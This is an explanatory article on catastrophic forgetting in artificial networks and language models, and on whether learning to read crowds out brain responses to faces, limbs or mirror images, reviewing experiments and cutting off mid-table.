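# Do newly learned abilities crowd out old ones in brains, neural networks and large language models?

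## What does it mean for one ability to crowd out another?

When a brain or an artificial neural network learns something new, it may lose part of what it could already do. Researchers who study artificial networks call an abrupt loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, and have studied it since the late 1980s. In humans, the best-studied case is reading. People invented writing only a few thousand years ago, too recently for a brain region to have evolved for it, so a child who learns to read must use brain tissue that already does something else. Some neuroscientists suspect that face recognition suffers as a result. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may also lose abilities whenever a developer trains a finished model further, whether to make it refuse dangerous requests, remove specific knowledge or improve its code.

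A network can forget an old ability after learning a new one even when it has plenty of room for both, and sometimes the "lost" ability is still there. It is natural to say that the new ability crowded out the old one, but this implies that the network had too little room. The cause matters in practice because a bigger network helps only if room was the problem.

### How a network learns, and how anyone knows what it has learned

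An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. An input activates the first layer, the activity passes from layer to layer, and the last layer gives the output. The network stores everything it has learned in its weights, and it usually uses the same weights for many abilities.

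Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) simulated a network that does sums and measured its loss by adding up the squared differences between each output unit's value and its correct value. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0.

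Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For every weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, and then moves the weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training repeats the step thousands or millions of times on fresh batches of examples. Pretraining does this on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues this process with the same network on a smaller, chosen set, and the loss usually covers only these new examples. If they are all Spanish, the loss doesn't measure errors in English, so training will take a step that improves the network's Spanish even if it makes its English worse.

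Researchers measure what a network can do by counting its right answers to questions it has not trained on, but this score covers only part of what "ability" means. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a model can do when prompted ideally, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. When they trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model further on legal data, its score on a standard knowledge test rose by 0.4% and its instruction-following score by 0.7%, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Researchers who ran only the standard tests would have missed this loss.

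### Three ways to lose English

Suppose a developer pretrains a model until it writes good English, then fine-tunes it on Spanish, and its English score drops. At least three things could explain the drop.

The network may be too small to hold both languages, which is crowding out in the strict sense. Every setting of the weights that is good at Spanish is then worse at English than the old setting was, so no training method can prevent English from getting worse. One can check for this by training a network of the same size on a mix of English and Spanish from the start. If that also fails, the network is probably too small, though badly run training can fail for other reasons. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar test in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They trained a model with only 6 million weights on mixtures with different shares of Spanish until further training stopped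 helping, and it could not reach a low loss on both languages at once.

Alternatively, one set of weights could have served both languages, but the Spanish training moved the weights elsewhere. This is overwriting, which most people call catastrophic forgetting. It can be identified by checking whether training on both languages together succeeds where training on them in sequence fails. Another version of the check needs less compute. It starts from the existing English model and penalises changes to its English during the Spanish training. Marek and colleagues had the model generate English text before fine-tuning, then penalised any change in its predictions on that text, measured by the KL divergence, which grows as one model's output probabilities move away from another's. Under this penalty, a model pretrained on just 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at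 English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight improved at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined how much it gained and lost. So the room for a new ability depends on how much a network has already stored as well as on its size, and a single loss of ability can be partly crowding out and partly overwriting.

In the remaining case, called masking, the network still has its English ability, but the usual inputs no longer bring it out. For example, the model might continue every English sentence in Spanish but return to fluent English after an explicit instruction or a handful of English examples. Masking results from a change in weights, as overwriting does, and it passes the same check, because a jointly trained model would have shown good English and the model trained in sequence does not. Anyone who suspects overwriting should therefore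 rule out masking first, by changing the prompt or retraining briefly.

Recovery after brief retraining is good evidence that knowledge survived only if the retraining could not have taught the answers afresh. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) ruled this out by testing a model on facts left out of the retraining. The model first learned facts about 100,000 fictitious people, such as their birthdays and universities, and learned to answer questions about them. It then trained on questions about 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. The researchers next retrained it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. A person's birthday cannot be worked out from other people's birthdays, so a model that had lost those facts would have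 scored close to zero. The model scored nearly 100% when retrained from the 150-step point, and 96% when retrained from the end of the new training.

Masking and lasting loss can also occur one after the other in a single training run. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on new facts. Its recall of certain old facts collapsed, partly recovered even though those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly and permanently declined. Testing the model only at the low point would not have shown whether the facts were lost or masked.

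While crowding out is an effect of new learning on old abilities, transfer is the effect of old learning on new learning, and it usually helps. English and Spanish share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary and grammar, so a model that has learned English should need less Spanish text than a model that starts from nothing. Researchers measure transfer by comparing these two models, and the first may well show substantial transfer even as its English gets worse. Transfer and forgetting have the same source. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) traced forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also lets a network generalise from old cases to new ones. Keeping each item's weights separate would protect the old items, but then nothing learned about one item would help with the next.

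### The ones and the twos

The problem got its name from an experiment on arithmetic. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen wanted to know whether networks of this type could serve as models of human memory. Researchers at the time mostly trained their networks on examples drawn at random from the full set. Children, by contrast, learn the easy sums first and the harder ones later, and McCloskey and Cohen copied this order.

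Their network was tiny, with 2,600 connections. Hetherington and Seidenberg, who rebuilt it, describe 28 input units, 50 units in a hidden middle layer and 24 output units, with every unit connected to all units in the next layer. Each of the two digits in a problem had its own 12 input units, and the other four input units stood for the operation (plus, minus, times or divided by). Half of the output units gave the tens of the answer and half the ones. The network represented each digit by activating three neighbouring units, so 3 and 4 shared two active units, while 3 and 8 shared none.

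McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 sums that contain a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and 1+9, until it made no mistakes. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two and kept testing it on the ones. Hetherington and Seidenberg report that its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after two. French reports that it fell to 20% within five passes and 1% after ten, and that by the fifteenth the network got none of the ones right.

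People forget more gradually than this. French compares the result with a 1959 study in which Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the old pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen also trained a network on a task more like the volunteers', and again it lost the old pairs all at once.

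Lack of room does not explain the arithmetic result. When McCloskey and Cohen trained the same network on all the single-digit sums together, it learned them, including the ones and twos, and it could learn the products as well. Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, later trained networks on one random pattern after another and compared a hidden layer of 5 units with one of 20. Recall was hardly different with the larger layer, and if anything slightly worse. Murre's explanation is that about half of the hidden units respond to any given pattern, so two patterns still share many units however large the layer is.

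It is harder to tell whether the ones were truly erased. Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with 16 ones and 16 twos, with no sum in both sets. Correct answers on the ones again collapsed, from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. They then borrowed a method from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied memory in the nineteenth century by measuring what he called savings, or how much faster a person relearns a list than learns a new one. After 40 passes through the twos, the network got 12.5% of the ones right. Three passes of retraining brought that to 86.3%, and five to 97.5%.

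Those figures are weaker evidence of a surviving memory than they seem, because the network was practising the same sums it was tested on. A better test is to compare the ones with the threes, which the network had never seen. Over the first five passes it did about equally well on both, but over the first 25 it did better on the ones. This was not because the ones were easier, since a network trained on both sets from the beginning did no better on either. So some trace of the ones had survived, but the effect was much smaller than the near-complete recovery that Zheng and colleagues found for birthdays. French adds that later studies found cases where the forgetting was not shallow in this way.

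Hetherington and Seidenberg also concluded that training in strict blocks caused the forgetting. Teachers don't drop the ones for good when they introduce the twos. In another simulation, Hetherington and Seidenberg introduced the ones, twos, threes, fours and fives in overlapping stages, so that older sums kept appearing for a while. After a last stage without any ones, the network still got between 12 and 13 of its 13 ones right. Mixing old examples into new training is now called replay, and it also works on modern networks. Marek and colleagues taught a small language model four tasks in a row (adding, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000). With ordinary training, each new task wiped out the earlier tasks. When the model also practised on examples of the old tasks that it had generated itself, it forgot none of them.

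Brains can show a similar effect. French describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They took as long to return to 40 as they had taken to switch to 8, so their earlier training at 40 saved no time. Rats that learned both intervals during the same period could later switch between them quickly. French cautiously interprets this difference between sequential and joint training as catastrophic forgetting.

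### Activity, weights and performance

Studies of forgetting measure three different things that are easily confused: activity, weights and performance. Brain scans record activity, meaning which patches of tissue respond when a person looks at a face or a word. The nearest equivalent in an artificial network is the pattern of activity in its hidden units. A network's weights correspond to the strength of the brain's synapses, the contacts between nerve cells. Anyone with access to the network's file can compare every weight before and after training, but nobody can measure synaptic strengths across a living human cortex. Performance is what the person or the model gets right on a test.

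A change in a network's weights, activity, performance or stored knowledge does not settle what happened to the other three. In the experiments of Palit and colleagues, training on new facts pushed the activity patterns for old facts in a common direction but left the differences between them largely intact. Recall of the old facts collapsed, then recovered when the researchers subtracted the common shift. The stored facts had therefore survived large changes in both activity and performance. The size of a weight change is also an unreliable guide to what a network has lost. French describes "weight cliffs", where a very small change in weights ruins what the network had learned, yet Marek and colleagues' high-capacity model changed its weights enough to learn Spanish and kept its English.

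The same caution applies to reading. If a patch of cortex responds to words in people who can read and to faces in people who cannot, the two groups differ in brain activity, but readers may be no worse at recognising faces. To find out, researchers have to test both groups on face recognition.

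## Does reading take brain territory from faces and objects?

People who can read have a patch on the underside of the left half of the brain, called the visual word form area, that responds strongly to writing. It sits in nearly the same place whatever language or script they use, and illiterate adults do not have it. Neighbouring patches are category-selective, meaning that each responds more strongly to one kind of picture, such as faces, tools, bodies or places, than to others. The closest face area lies slightly nearer the midline, on a fold of cortex called the fusiform gyrus.

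In 2007 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed the neuronal recycling hypothesis to explain why reading, though a recent invention, uses the same spot in almost everyone's brain. They suggested that a cultural skill takes over circuits that already do a similar job, and that few circuits suit reading. *The emergence of the visual word form* (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, 2018) lists some likely requirements. The tissue should receive fine detail from the centre of gaze, respond to the junctions where lines meet (which give letters their shapes), and connect to the spoken language areas, which are on the left in most people.

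The hypothesis predicts that learning to read will raise this patch's response to words and lower its response to faces or objects (Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues, 2024, *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*). This could happen in two ways. Tissue that used to respond to faces could switch to words, which would be replacement. Or tissue that had no strong preference yet could start responding to words and so keep the face area from growing into it later, which researchers call blocking. Unlike replacement, blocking would not remove a response the child's brain already had, but it would leave the left face area smaller than it would have been. Either way, adult readers would have a weaker face response on the left than adults who cannot read, so comparing the two groups cannot distinguish replacement from blocking.

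### Adults who can and cannot read

In the best-known comparison, *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults, of whom 10 were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults and 31 had learned as children. Functional MRI tracked changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of nerve-cell activity, while the volunteers watched for a star among pictures of faces, houses, tools, checkerboards and strings of letters. Better-off people may see more faces, so the researchers also compared the illiterate volunteers with 11 readers of similar social and economic background.

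The visual word form area responded more strongly to letters in people who read better, and reading performance accounted for 46.5% of the variation between people. The area also responded to pictures, especially of faces and tools, but its response to faces was weaker in readers. The clearest evidence for this difference comes from comparing the 10 illiterate volunteers with the 11 matched readers (P = 0.003, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand). Across all 63 people, there was only a weak trend for the face response to fall as reading performance rose (P = 0.09), and the declines for houses and tools were weaker still.

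To see where the face response had changed, Dehaene and colleagues found the point near each person's word area that responded most strongly to faces compared with houses. They measured the response there and in rings around it. A scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes a few millimetres across. At the peak, and in the rings two and four voxels out, reading made no difference. The face response was weaker in better readers only in the rings six and eight voxels out (P = 0.037 and 0.015). Earlier work had shown that the face area's peak is already adult-like by about age seven to eleven and that the area then spreads outwards. The researchers concluded that reading interferes with this spread but does not affect the centre, and they called the competition "modest". It was stronger in people who had gone to school as children than in those who had learned to read as adults, though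 the late learners also read less fluently.

In a larger study, *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019) scanned more than 90 adults in northern India, from completely illiterate to highly literate, and found no competition. Images other than text activated as much cortex in readers as in non-readers. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, the areas for faces, houses and tools did not differ in location or size between the two groups. Text and faces also produced more similar patterns of activity in readers than in non-readers, especially in the left hemisphere. If words had displaced faces from shared tissue, one would expect the patterns to be less alike.

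The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. When Dehaene and colleagues compared people across the whole range of reading ability, as Hervais-Adelman and colleagues did, they also found little evidence of a decline at the word area. Both groups found that literacy strengthened responses to text and many kinds of pictures at the back of the brain, where visual processing begins.

### What the word area did before reading

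Another weakness of adult scans is that averaging over many people blurs neighbouring areas together, so a spot may seem to respond to both words and faces when every individual has two separate spots. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues avoided this by repeatedly scanning the same ten French children, who were about six years old. They scanned the children six times, roughly every two months, from the end of kindergarten to the end of the first school year, and scanned eight of them again a year later. In the first session the children could read at most seven words a minute, and by the end of the school year they averaged 33. In the scanner they looked for the cartoon character Waldo among pictures of words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies.

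There was no sign of a word area in the first two sessions. It appeared two to four months after the start of school, already in its adult location. The researchers picked out the voxels that responded more to words than to other pictures in the final sessions, about 172 per child, and checked how those voxels had responded earlier. Their average response over the first five sessions was 0.51 for tools, 0.32 for bodies, 0.11 for houses and 0.09 for faces. These responses did not fall as the children learned to read, and the face area did not shrink or move on either side of the brain.

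This is strong evidence that learning to read doesn't replace existing responses to faces, at least in the first year. To reconcile it with the weaker face response in literate adults, Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues proposed that reading instead blocks face responses from spreading. In their model, a six-year-old's cortex still has uncommitted patches. If the child goes to school, some of these patches come to respond to words. Otherwise, responses to faces and tools gradually spread into them.

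Nobody saw this happen in the scans, and to see it researchers would need to follow children who do not learn to read. One part of the model also failed a direct test, because before school the voxels that would later respond to words were no less selective among tools, houses, faces and bodies than the surrounding voxels were. However, the surrounding voxels became more selective among these pictures during the study while the word voxels did not, which does fit the model.

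### The shrinking response to limbs

The body pictures in the French study showed whole standing figures without heads, and none showed hands or arms separately. *Cortical recycling in high-level visual cortex during childhood development* (Nordt, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) did include limbs, and its results look much more like replacement. The study followed 29 children, aged 5 to 12 at the start, for one to five years and scanned them in 128 sessions. Between the ages of 5–9 and 13–17, the volume of left-hemisphere cortex selective for words doubled, from about 500 to about 1,000 cubic millimetres, while limb-selective volume halved. Face-selective volume grew in both hemispheres, and volume selective for whole bodies did not clearly change. In the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study shows children recycle brain regions when acquiring new skills* (2021), Nordt said the result challenges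 the theory that word areas form on "previously uncommitted cortex".

But selectivity is a relative measure. Nordt and colleagues counted a voxel as limb-selective if it responded clearly more to limbs than to the other categories, so it could lose that status because its response to limbs fell or because its response to something else rose. When they looked at each response separately, they found some of both. In the tissue that became word-selective, the response to words rose and the response to limbs did not change significantly. In the tissue that stopped being limb-selective, the response to limbs fell and the response to adult faces rose, but the response to words did not.

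The researchers also found that, in the new word tissue, higher selectivity for words went with lower selectivity for limbs and faces. Some of this comes from how selectivity is calculated, since a stronger response to words lowers the limb score even if the response to limbs stays the same. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because limb selectivity in this tissue also fell with age when the researchers left words out of the calculation.

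Reading is unlikely to be the only cause of the decline in limb-selective volume. That volume fell by 3.8 cubic millimetres a month on the left and 3.4 on the right, yet word-selective volume grew only on the left. The two sides differed more within the main limb area, which lost 1.7 cubic millimetres a month on the left and 0.9 on the right. Reading might account for the extra loss on the left, but something else must be reducing limb-selective volume on both sides.

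Cohnen, Kahler and colleagues (2026), in *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood*, suggest that limb areas shrink partly because people look at different things as they grow up. They cite eye-tracking studies in which young children looked more at hands and adults looked more at text. Their own scans compared 21 children aged 10 to 12 with 20 adults. On the underside of the left temporal lobe, the adults again had fewer limb-selective voxels but about as many body-selective ones. Limb areas on the outer side of the brain were also smaller in adults, averaging 357 voxels on the left, compared with 718 in children.

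The results for words were mixed. In the left hemisphere, adults had more voxels selective for made-up words than children, though on the underside of the brain this difference was only a trend after correction for the number of tests. There was no difference for real German words. Nordt and colleagues had also used made-up words. If reading takes over limb tissue, the effect should appear for words that people read every day. Cohnen and colleagues suggest that the brain searches its vocabulary for a match to a made-up word, and that this takes longer in adults because they know more words. If so, part of the apparent growth of the word area reflects a larger vocabulary.

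A study by Dalski and colleagues, which Cohnen and colleagues describe, provides better evidence for a link with reading. It followed children from before they started school to the end of their first school year. In the word areas, selectivity for limbs fell as selectivity for words rose. The timing suggests a link with school, though not necessarily with reading, because children who start school learn many other things as well.

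### Thirty hours of letters

Yeatman and colleagues used a randomised trial to separate the effects of learning to read from those of other schooling. They assigned 48 children, most of them about five years old, to one of two summer camps, each with 30 hours of teaching over two weeks. One camp taught letters, their sounds and how to blend them into short words. The other taught vocabulary, grammar and listening comprehension without any text. Before and after the camps, they measured the children's brain responses to made-up words, faces and cars with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that nerve cells produce. This method can time a response to the millisecond but blurs signals from neighbouring brain areas together.

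The children in the letter camp learned more letters and sounds than those in the language group. In the region of the word area, the two groups' responses to words diverged relative to their responses to cars (P = 0.002), but not relative to their responses to faces (P = 0.41). Most of the difference came from a drop in the language group's response to words, while the letter group's response hardly rose. Neither recycling nor any other theory the researchers knew of had predicted that drop.

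In the letter group, changes in the responses to words and faces were positively correlated (+0.48). This counts against a direct trade, in which the children whose response to words rose most would also be the ones whose response to faces fell most. It does not show that reading strengthens the response to faces, because a child who was more alert in the second session would probably have responded more strongly to everything. When the researchers added 16 more children who had taken the letter course, the response to words clearly rose and the responses to faces and cars stayed stable. However, the children in the trial still had no word-selective response after two weeks of learning letters, so the trial would not have detected competition that starts with fluent reading.

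### Do words push faces to the right?

In most adults, responses to words are stronger on the left side of the brain and responses to faces are stronger on the right. The likely reason for words is that most people's language areas are on the left. Reviewing earlier work in *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex*, Blauch, Plaut and colleagues (2025) note that the word area tends to be on the right in people whose language areas are on the right. It is less clear why responses to faces are stronger on the right. One idea is that words take up space on the left as children learn to read, so face responses have to develop mostly on the right.

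Two of the studies already described seem to support this. Dehaene and colleagues found that the response to faces in the right fusiform gyrus rose with reading performance, and Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues found the same in their ten children, even after allowing for age. But Dehaene and colleagues did not find this effect when they compared the illiterate adults with the 11 matched readers, or when they looked only at adults who had never gone to school. The difference was mostly between people who lived in cities and people who lived in the countryside, whether or not they could read. In the matched comparison, readers had a weaker response to faces on both sides of the brain, which is not what one would expect if the response had moved from left to right.

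Displacement also makes a prediction about individuals. People whose word responses lean most strongly to the left should have face responses that lean most strongly to the right. Blauch and colleagues tested this in 55 right-handed young adults. For each person and each category, they added up the selectivity in each hemisphere and calculated a laterality index:

laterality index = (left − right) / (left + right)

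The index is +1 if all the selectivity is on the left and −1 if all on the right. Displacement predicts a negative correlation between the indices for words and faces, but Blauch and colleagues did not find one. There was no clear correlation when they measured the response to each category against the response to all the others. When they used periods without pictures as the baseline instead, the correlation was strongly positive (0.71), and it remained positive (0.32) after they removed the part that words and faces shared with objects.

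Some baselines bias the result towards finding competition between faces and words. Suppose the face score is the response to faces minus the response to words, and the word score is the reverse. The two scores will tend to move in opposite directions even if the underlying responses are unrelated.

The best recent evidence for displacement comes from a conference abstract, *Neuroplastic mechanisms underlying the emergence of VWFA over reading acquisition* (Han, Turesky and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scanned 69 children, 22 of them both at the start of reading and at least a year later. At the later point, children with more left-sided word areas had more right-sided face areas, with a correlation of 0.49 in the whole sample and 0.75 among the 22 children scanned twice. Some correlation was to be expected, because each score was calculated by subtracting the response to the other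 category. However, the same scores showed no significant correlation at the start of reading, though the children had no detectable word area then. The researchers also found that voxels that stopped being face-selective were closer to the new word area than voxels that stayed face-selective. They interpret this as blocking, but it could also mean only that those voxels had begun to respond to words.

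Blauch and colleagues did find signs of competition between faces and tools. In the much larger Human Connectome Project, people whose tool responses leaned left tended to have face responses that leaned right, although the correlation was weak. Face responses also leaned further right in people whose language responses leaned left, and they tended to be on the same side as responses to social interactions. One theory that fits these results is that language takes up space in the left temporal lobe, so social perception develops more on the right, and face areas do too because they work closely with it. If so, face responses would lean right even in someone who never learned to read.

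Words and faces may still compete when the brain has very little space for them. Yeatman and colleagues mention a study of people who had lost visual cortex in the right hemisphere to surgery. The study found evidence of competition between word and face responses in the remaining left hemisphere.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the pictures used. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues showed tools but no separate limbs, while Nordt and colleagues showed limbs but no hand tools. Brain responses to hands and tools overlap, so the tissue that responded weakly to tools and bodies in the French children might have responded more strongly to hands. The two teams may therefore have described the same change differently. Dehaene and colleagues did not show their adult volunteers limbs either. Knowing whether illiterate adults keep a large limb area would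 separate the effect of reading from the effect of growing up.

The studies also covered very different lengths of time. A study can detect blocking only over a period in which the face area would otherwise have grown. In the French children, face-selective volume did not change significantly on either side during the first school year, so there may have been little growth to block. Over the longer period that Nordt and colleagues studied, the left face area grew even though the children were learning to read. Volume selective for adult faces increased by 0.9 cubic millimetres a month on the left and 1.3 on the right, and volume selective for children's faces by 2.0 on the left and 2.2 on the right. Reading therefore at most slowed the growth on the left.

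Small samples make it hard to choose between the remaining explanations. A study of 10 children could easily miss a modest decline in the response to faces, and a comparison of 10 illiterate adults with 11 readers could easily overestimate the difference between them. Comparisons of adults also mix the effects of reading with those of schooling, income and where people live. Following the same children over time removes the differences between people, but the children get older as they learn to read, so the effects of reading and age are hard to separate. Only the randomised trial avoids both problems, but it lasted two weeks.

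There is fairly strong evidence that learning to read does not displace the brain's responses to faces. The new word area does not form in the centre of the face area, and in the French children, the tissue it took over had hardly responded to faces before. Some loss at the edges of the left face area is plausible, but Hervais-Adelman and colleagues did not find it in the largest study of literacy. The decline in the response to limbs is better established, since it appeared in separate groups of children, but how much of it is due to reading is unclear.

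None of these studies shows that the cortex ran out of room. In the French children, the word voxels kept their response to tools, so the same small piece of tissue could begin responding to words without losing its earlier response. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues suggest that separate clusters of cells inside each voxel might handle words and tools, or that the same cells might respond to both in different combinations. Their voxels were three millimetres across, too large to tell which. Cohnen and colleagues leave open whether the shrinking limb response makes people worse at anything in practice, such as judging actions, goals and emotions from the sight of hands.

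## Do readers become worse at seeing anything else?

Dehaene and Cohen's neuronal recycling hypothesis predicts that a new cultural skill will cause "small losses in perceptual and cognitive abilities" that relied on the same cortex. If this happens with reading, people who can read should be slightly worse at recognising faces or objects than people who never learned. Rossion and Lochy (2021), in *Is human face recognition lateralized to the right hemisphere*, reviewed the research and found no study of adults in which literacy had harmed face recognition, and several in which readers did better.

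### Recognising faces and objects

The most direct test is *Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition?* (van Paridon et al., 2021), which compared 97 literate, low-literate and illiterate people from the same socioeconomic background. Better readers were better at recognising objects. People who have been to school are used to taking tests, so the researchers adjusted the scores for this and for cognitive ability, and the advantage remained. Rossion and Lochy are still cautious, because the better readers also reasoned better about visual patterns and remembered longer strings of digits. The adjustment removes such differences only to the extent that the tests measure them.

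In *Literacy acquisition facilitates inversion effects for faces*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 15 illiterate and 15 literate adults from one village in central China. They were aged 53 to 77, and nearly all were women. They saw a face for 0.6 seconds, then a blank screen, then a second face, and judged whether the two faces were the same. The literate adults were right 81% of the time and the illiterate adults 73%. Both groups scored 94% on houses, but the houses may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

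Half of the pictures were upside down. Turning a face upside down disrupts the arrangement of its features and makes it harder to recognise. Researchers use the size of this drop in recognition, called the inversion effect, to measure how much a person relies on the arrangement. Across faces and houses together, literate adults led by 92% to 86% on upright pictures but only by 83% to 81% on inverted ones. If they had simply been more used to tests, they should have had a similar advantage in both orientations. The evidence that their advantage differed between orientations was weak (P = 0.046). A second experiment, using faces with only coarse or only fine detail, showed the same pattern, but most of the volunteers had also taken part in the first.

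Yang and colleagues point out that the literate women may have met more people at school and so had more practice with faces. City life could have a similar effect. Rossion and Lochy cite research in which the size of people's home towns affected how well they learned new faces. Most of these confounds favour readers, so they could hide a small loss from learning to read. The adult studies are still good evidence against a large loss.

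Studies of children have the same problem. The ability to tell faces apart improves slowly and may not peak until about age 30, so learning to read might slow the improvement without causing a decline. Rossion and Lochy found no evidence that this ability dips when children start school, but children also see many new faces then. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* (Fernandes and Kolinsky, 2015) describes a large study by Santi and colleagues in which learning to read had no effect on children's scores on general tests of visual skill. Fernandes and Kolinsky suggest that reading may affect only the visual habits that interfere with it.

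### Seeing wholes and parts

Literacy may also change how people look at a face without making them better or worse at recognising it. People tend to see a face as a whole, which makes it hard to judge one half while ignoring the other. Researchers measure this with the composite task, in which a volunteer sees two faces in turn and judges whether, say, the top halves match, whether or not the bottom halves do. The more the irrelevant halves affect the answer, the more holistic the person's perception is. Shifting the top and bottom of each face out of line usually weakens the effect.

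In a 2013 experiment described in *Let's face it* (Ventura, 2014), Ventura and his colleagues gave the composite task to literate and illiterate adults. The literate adults processed both faces and houses less holistically. This helps in the task, because the other half of the picture is a distraction. Ventura interprets it as a more flexible strategy that lets readers pick out parts when they need to.

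The Chinese results seem to conflict with this, since a larger inversion effect suggests that readers rely more on the arrangement of a face. Yang and colleagues suggest that the composite task measures how well people ignore part of a face, which may have little to do with how sensitive they are to its layout. Alternatively, they suggest the script may matter, because Ventura's volunteers read Portuguese, which arranges simple letters in a line, while Chinese characters have a complex two-dimensional layout. Neither study shows that readers recognise fewer faces.

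### Words and faces in the same person

If words and faces compete, people who are good at one might be worse at the other. In *Competition or cooperation in word and face processing?*, Starrfelt, Petersen and colleagues (2025) tested this in 694 Danish adults aged 41 to 71, who tried to recognise words and faces immediately after seeing them and an hour later. At both times, people who did better with words also did better with faces, and differences in general visual ability did not explain this. But a good memory would help with both tasks, so the result is better evidence against a strong trade-off than against a weak one.

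Evidence from brain injuries suggests that reading and face recognition are partly separate abilities. *Face and Word Recognition Can Be Selectively Affected by Brain Injury* (Robotham and Starrfelt, 2017) reviewed 15 studies of people with brain damage or developmental disorders. Many people with prosopagnosia, a severe difficulty in recognising faces, read normally. In one study, four out of five people with prosopagnosia from brain damage performed normally on all seven reading tests. The review found weaker evidence that people can lose the ability to read and still recognise faces normally.

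If learning to read took resources away from face recognition, people with dyslexia might be better at recognizing faces. Neither of the two dyslexia studies that Robotham and Starrfelt describe found this. In one, dyslexic volunteers named faces about as well as other people, and in the other they did worse on two tests of face recognition. But dyslexia affects more of the brain than the reading network, so poor face recognition may have a separate cause.

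Words and faces can interfere with each other when a person sees both at once. In *Category specificity in holistic processing*, Ventura, Pereira and Liu (2026) describe their earlier finding that people perceived a face less holistically when an intact word overlapped it, and a word less holistically when an intact face did. In two new experiments, with 34 and 39 volunteers, they found no clear interference between bodies and either faces or words. But the volunteers showed little sign of seeing the bodies holistically, which left little for a face or word to disrupt. Momentary interference is also poor evidence of lasting decline, because two skills may use the same tissue at different times without either getting worse.

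### Doubts about displacement

Rossion and Lochy doubt that reading pushes face recognition to the right side of the brain, mainly because of evidence from babies. Researchers showed six pictures a second to infants four to six months old, with a face as every fifth picture, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Faces appeared 1.2 times a second, so a signal repeating at that rate must come from the brain telling faces apart from other objects. That signal was stronger over the right side of the head, and later studies found the same, bringing the total to more than 100 infants. The babies were years away from learning to read, so reading cannot be the reason.

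However, the same method gives equal responses on both sides of the brain at age five and at ages eight to twelve. Rossion and Lochy acknowledge that if the early preference for the right side fades and later returns, reading could still contribute to its return. They add that the result depends on the task. In 52 preschool children, the response that distinguished faces from objects was equal on both sides, but the response that distinguished one person's face from another's was stronger on the right.

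Rossion and Lochy also criticise the evidence from readers. In one study of 34 children, better readers had face responses that were more concentrated in the right side of the brain, but the correlation disappeared when the sample grew to 52. In the brain scans by Dehaene and colleagues, the Portuguese adults who had learned to read late were relatively poor readers. If reading skill reduced the word area's response to faces, that response should have been stronger in these adults, but it was among the weakest. Rossion and Lochy still think that competition with spoken language may help explain why face recognition relies more on the right side of the brain.

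### Mirror images

The best candidate for a loss caused by learning to read is a change in how people see mirror images. A cup is the same cup whether its handle points left or right, and the visual system treats the two views as equivalent. This tendency, called mirror invariance, appears in babies at three or four months and in monkeys, and *Written Language Acquisition* (2022) suggests that it is at least 25 million years old. It causes difficulty in the Latin alphabet, where b and d are different letters. Many children confuse such pairs at first, and some still do after two or three years of practice.

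Adults who never learned to read have trouble telling mirror images apart. In a test by Fernandes and Kolinsky, illiterate adults had to say whether two pictures were identical, including their orientation. They correctly answered "different" only 65% of the time when the second picture was a mirror image of the first, compared with over 80% when it was rotated on the page. People who had missed school as children but learned to read in adult classes were much better at spotting mirror images, so the ability doesn't depend on growing older or on childhood schooling.

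To find out whether the new ability has a cost, Kolinsky and Fernandes (2014), in *A cultural side effect*, reversed the task. Volunteers saw a familiar object, such as a tool or a piece of furniture, for two seconds, and half a second later saw a second picture. They had to answer "same" if it was the same object, whichever way it faced. Noticing the orientation was now a distraction. The 17 illiterate adults, 15 late readers and 15 people who had learned at school came from similar social backgrounds and lived in similar places. Averaged over the two kinds of object in the experiment, their response times for correct "same" answers were:

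| Group | Identical picture | Mirror image | Rotated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 827 ms | 817 ms | 844 ms |
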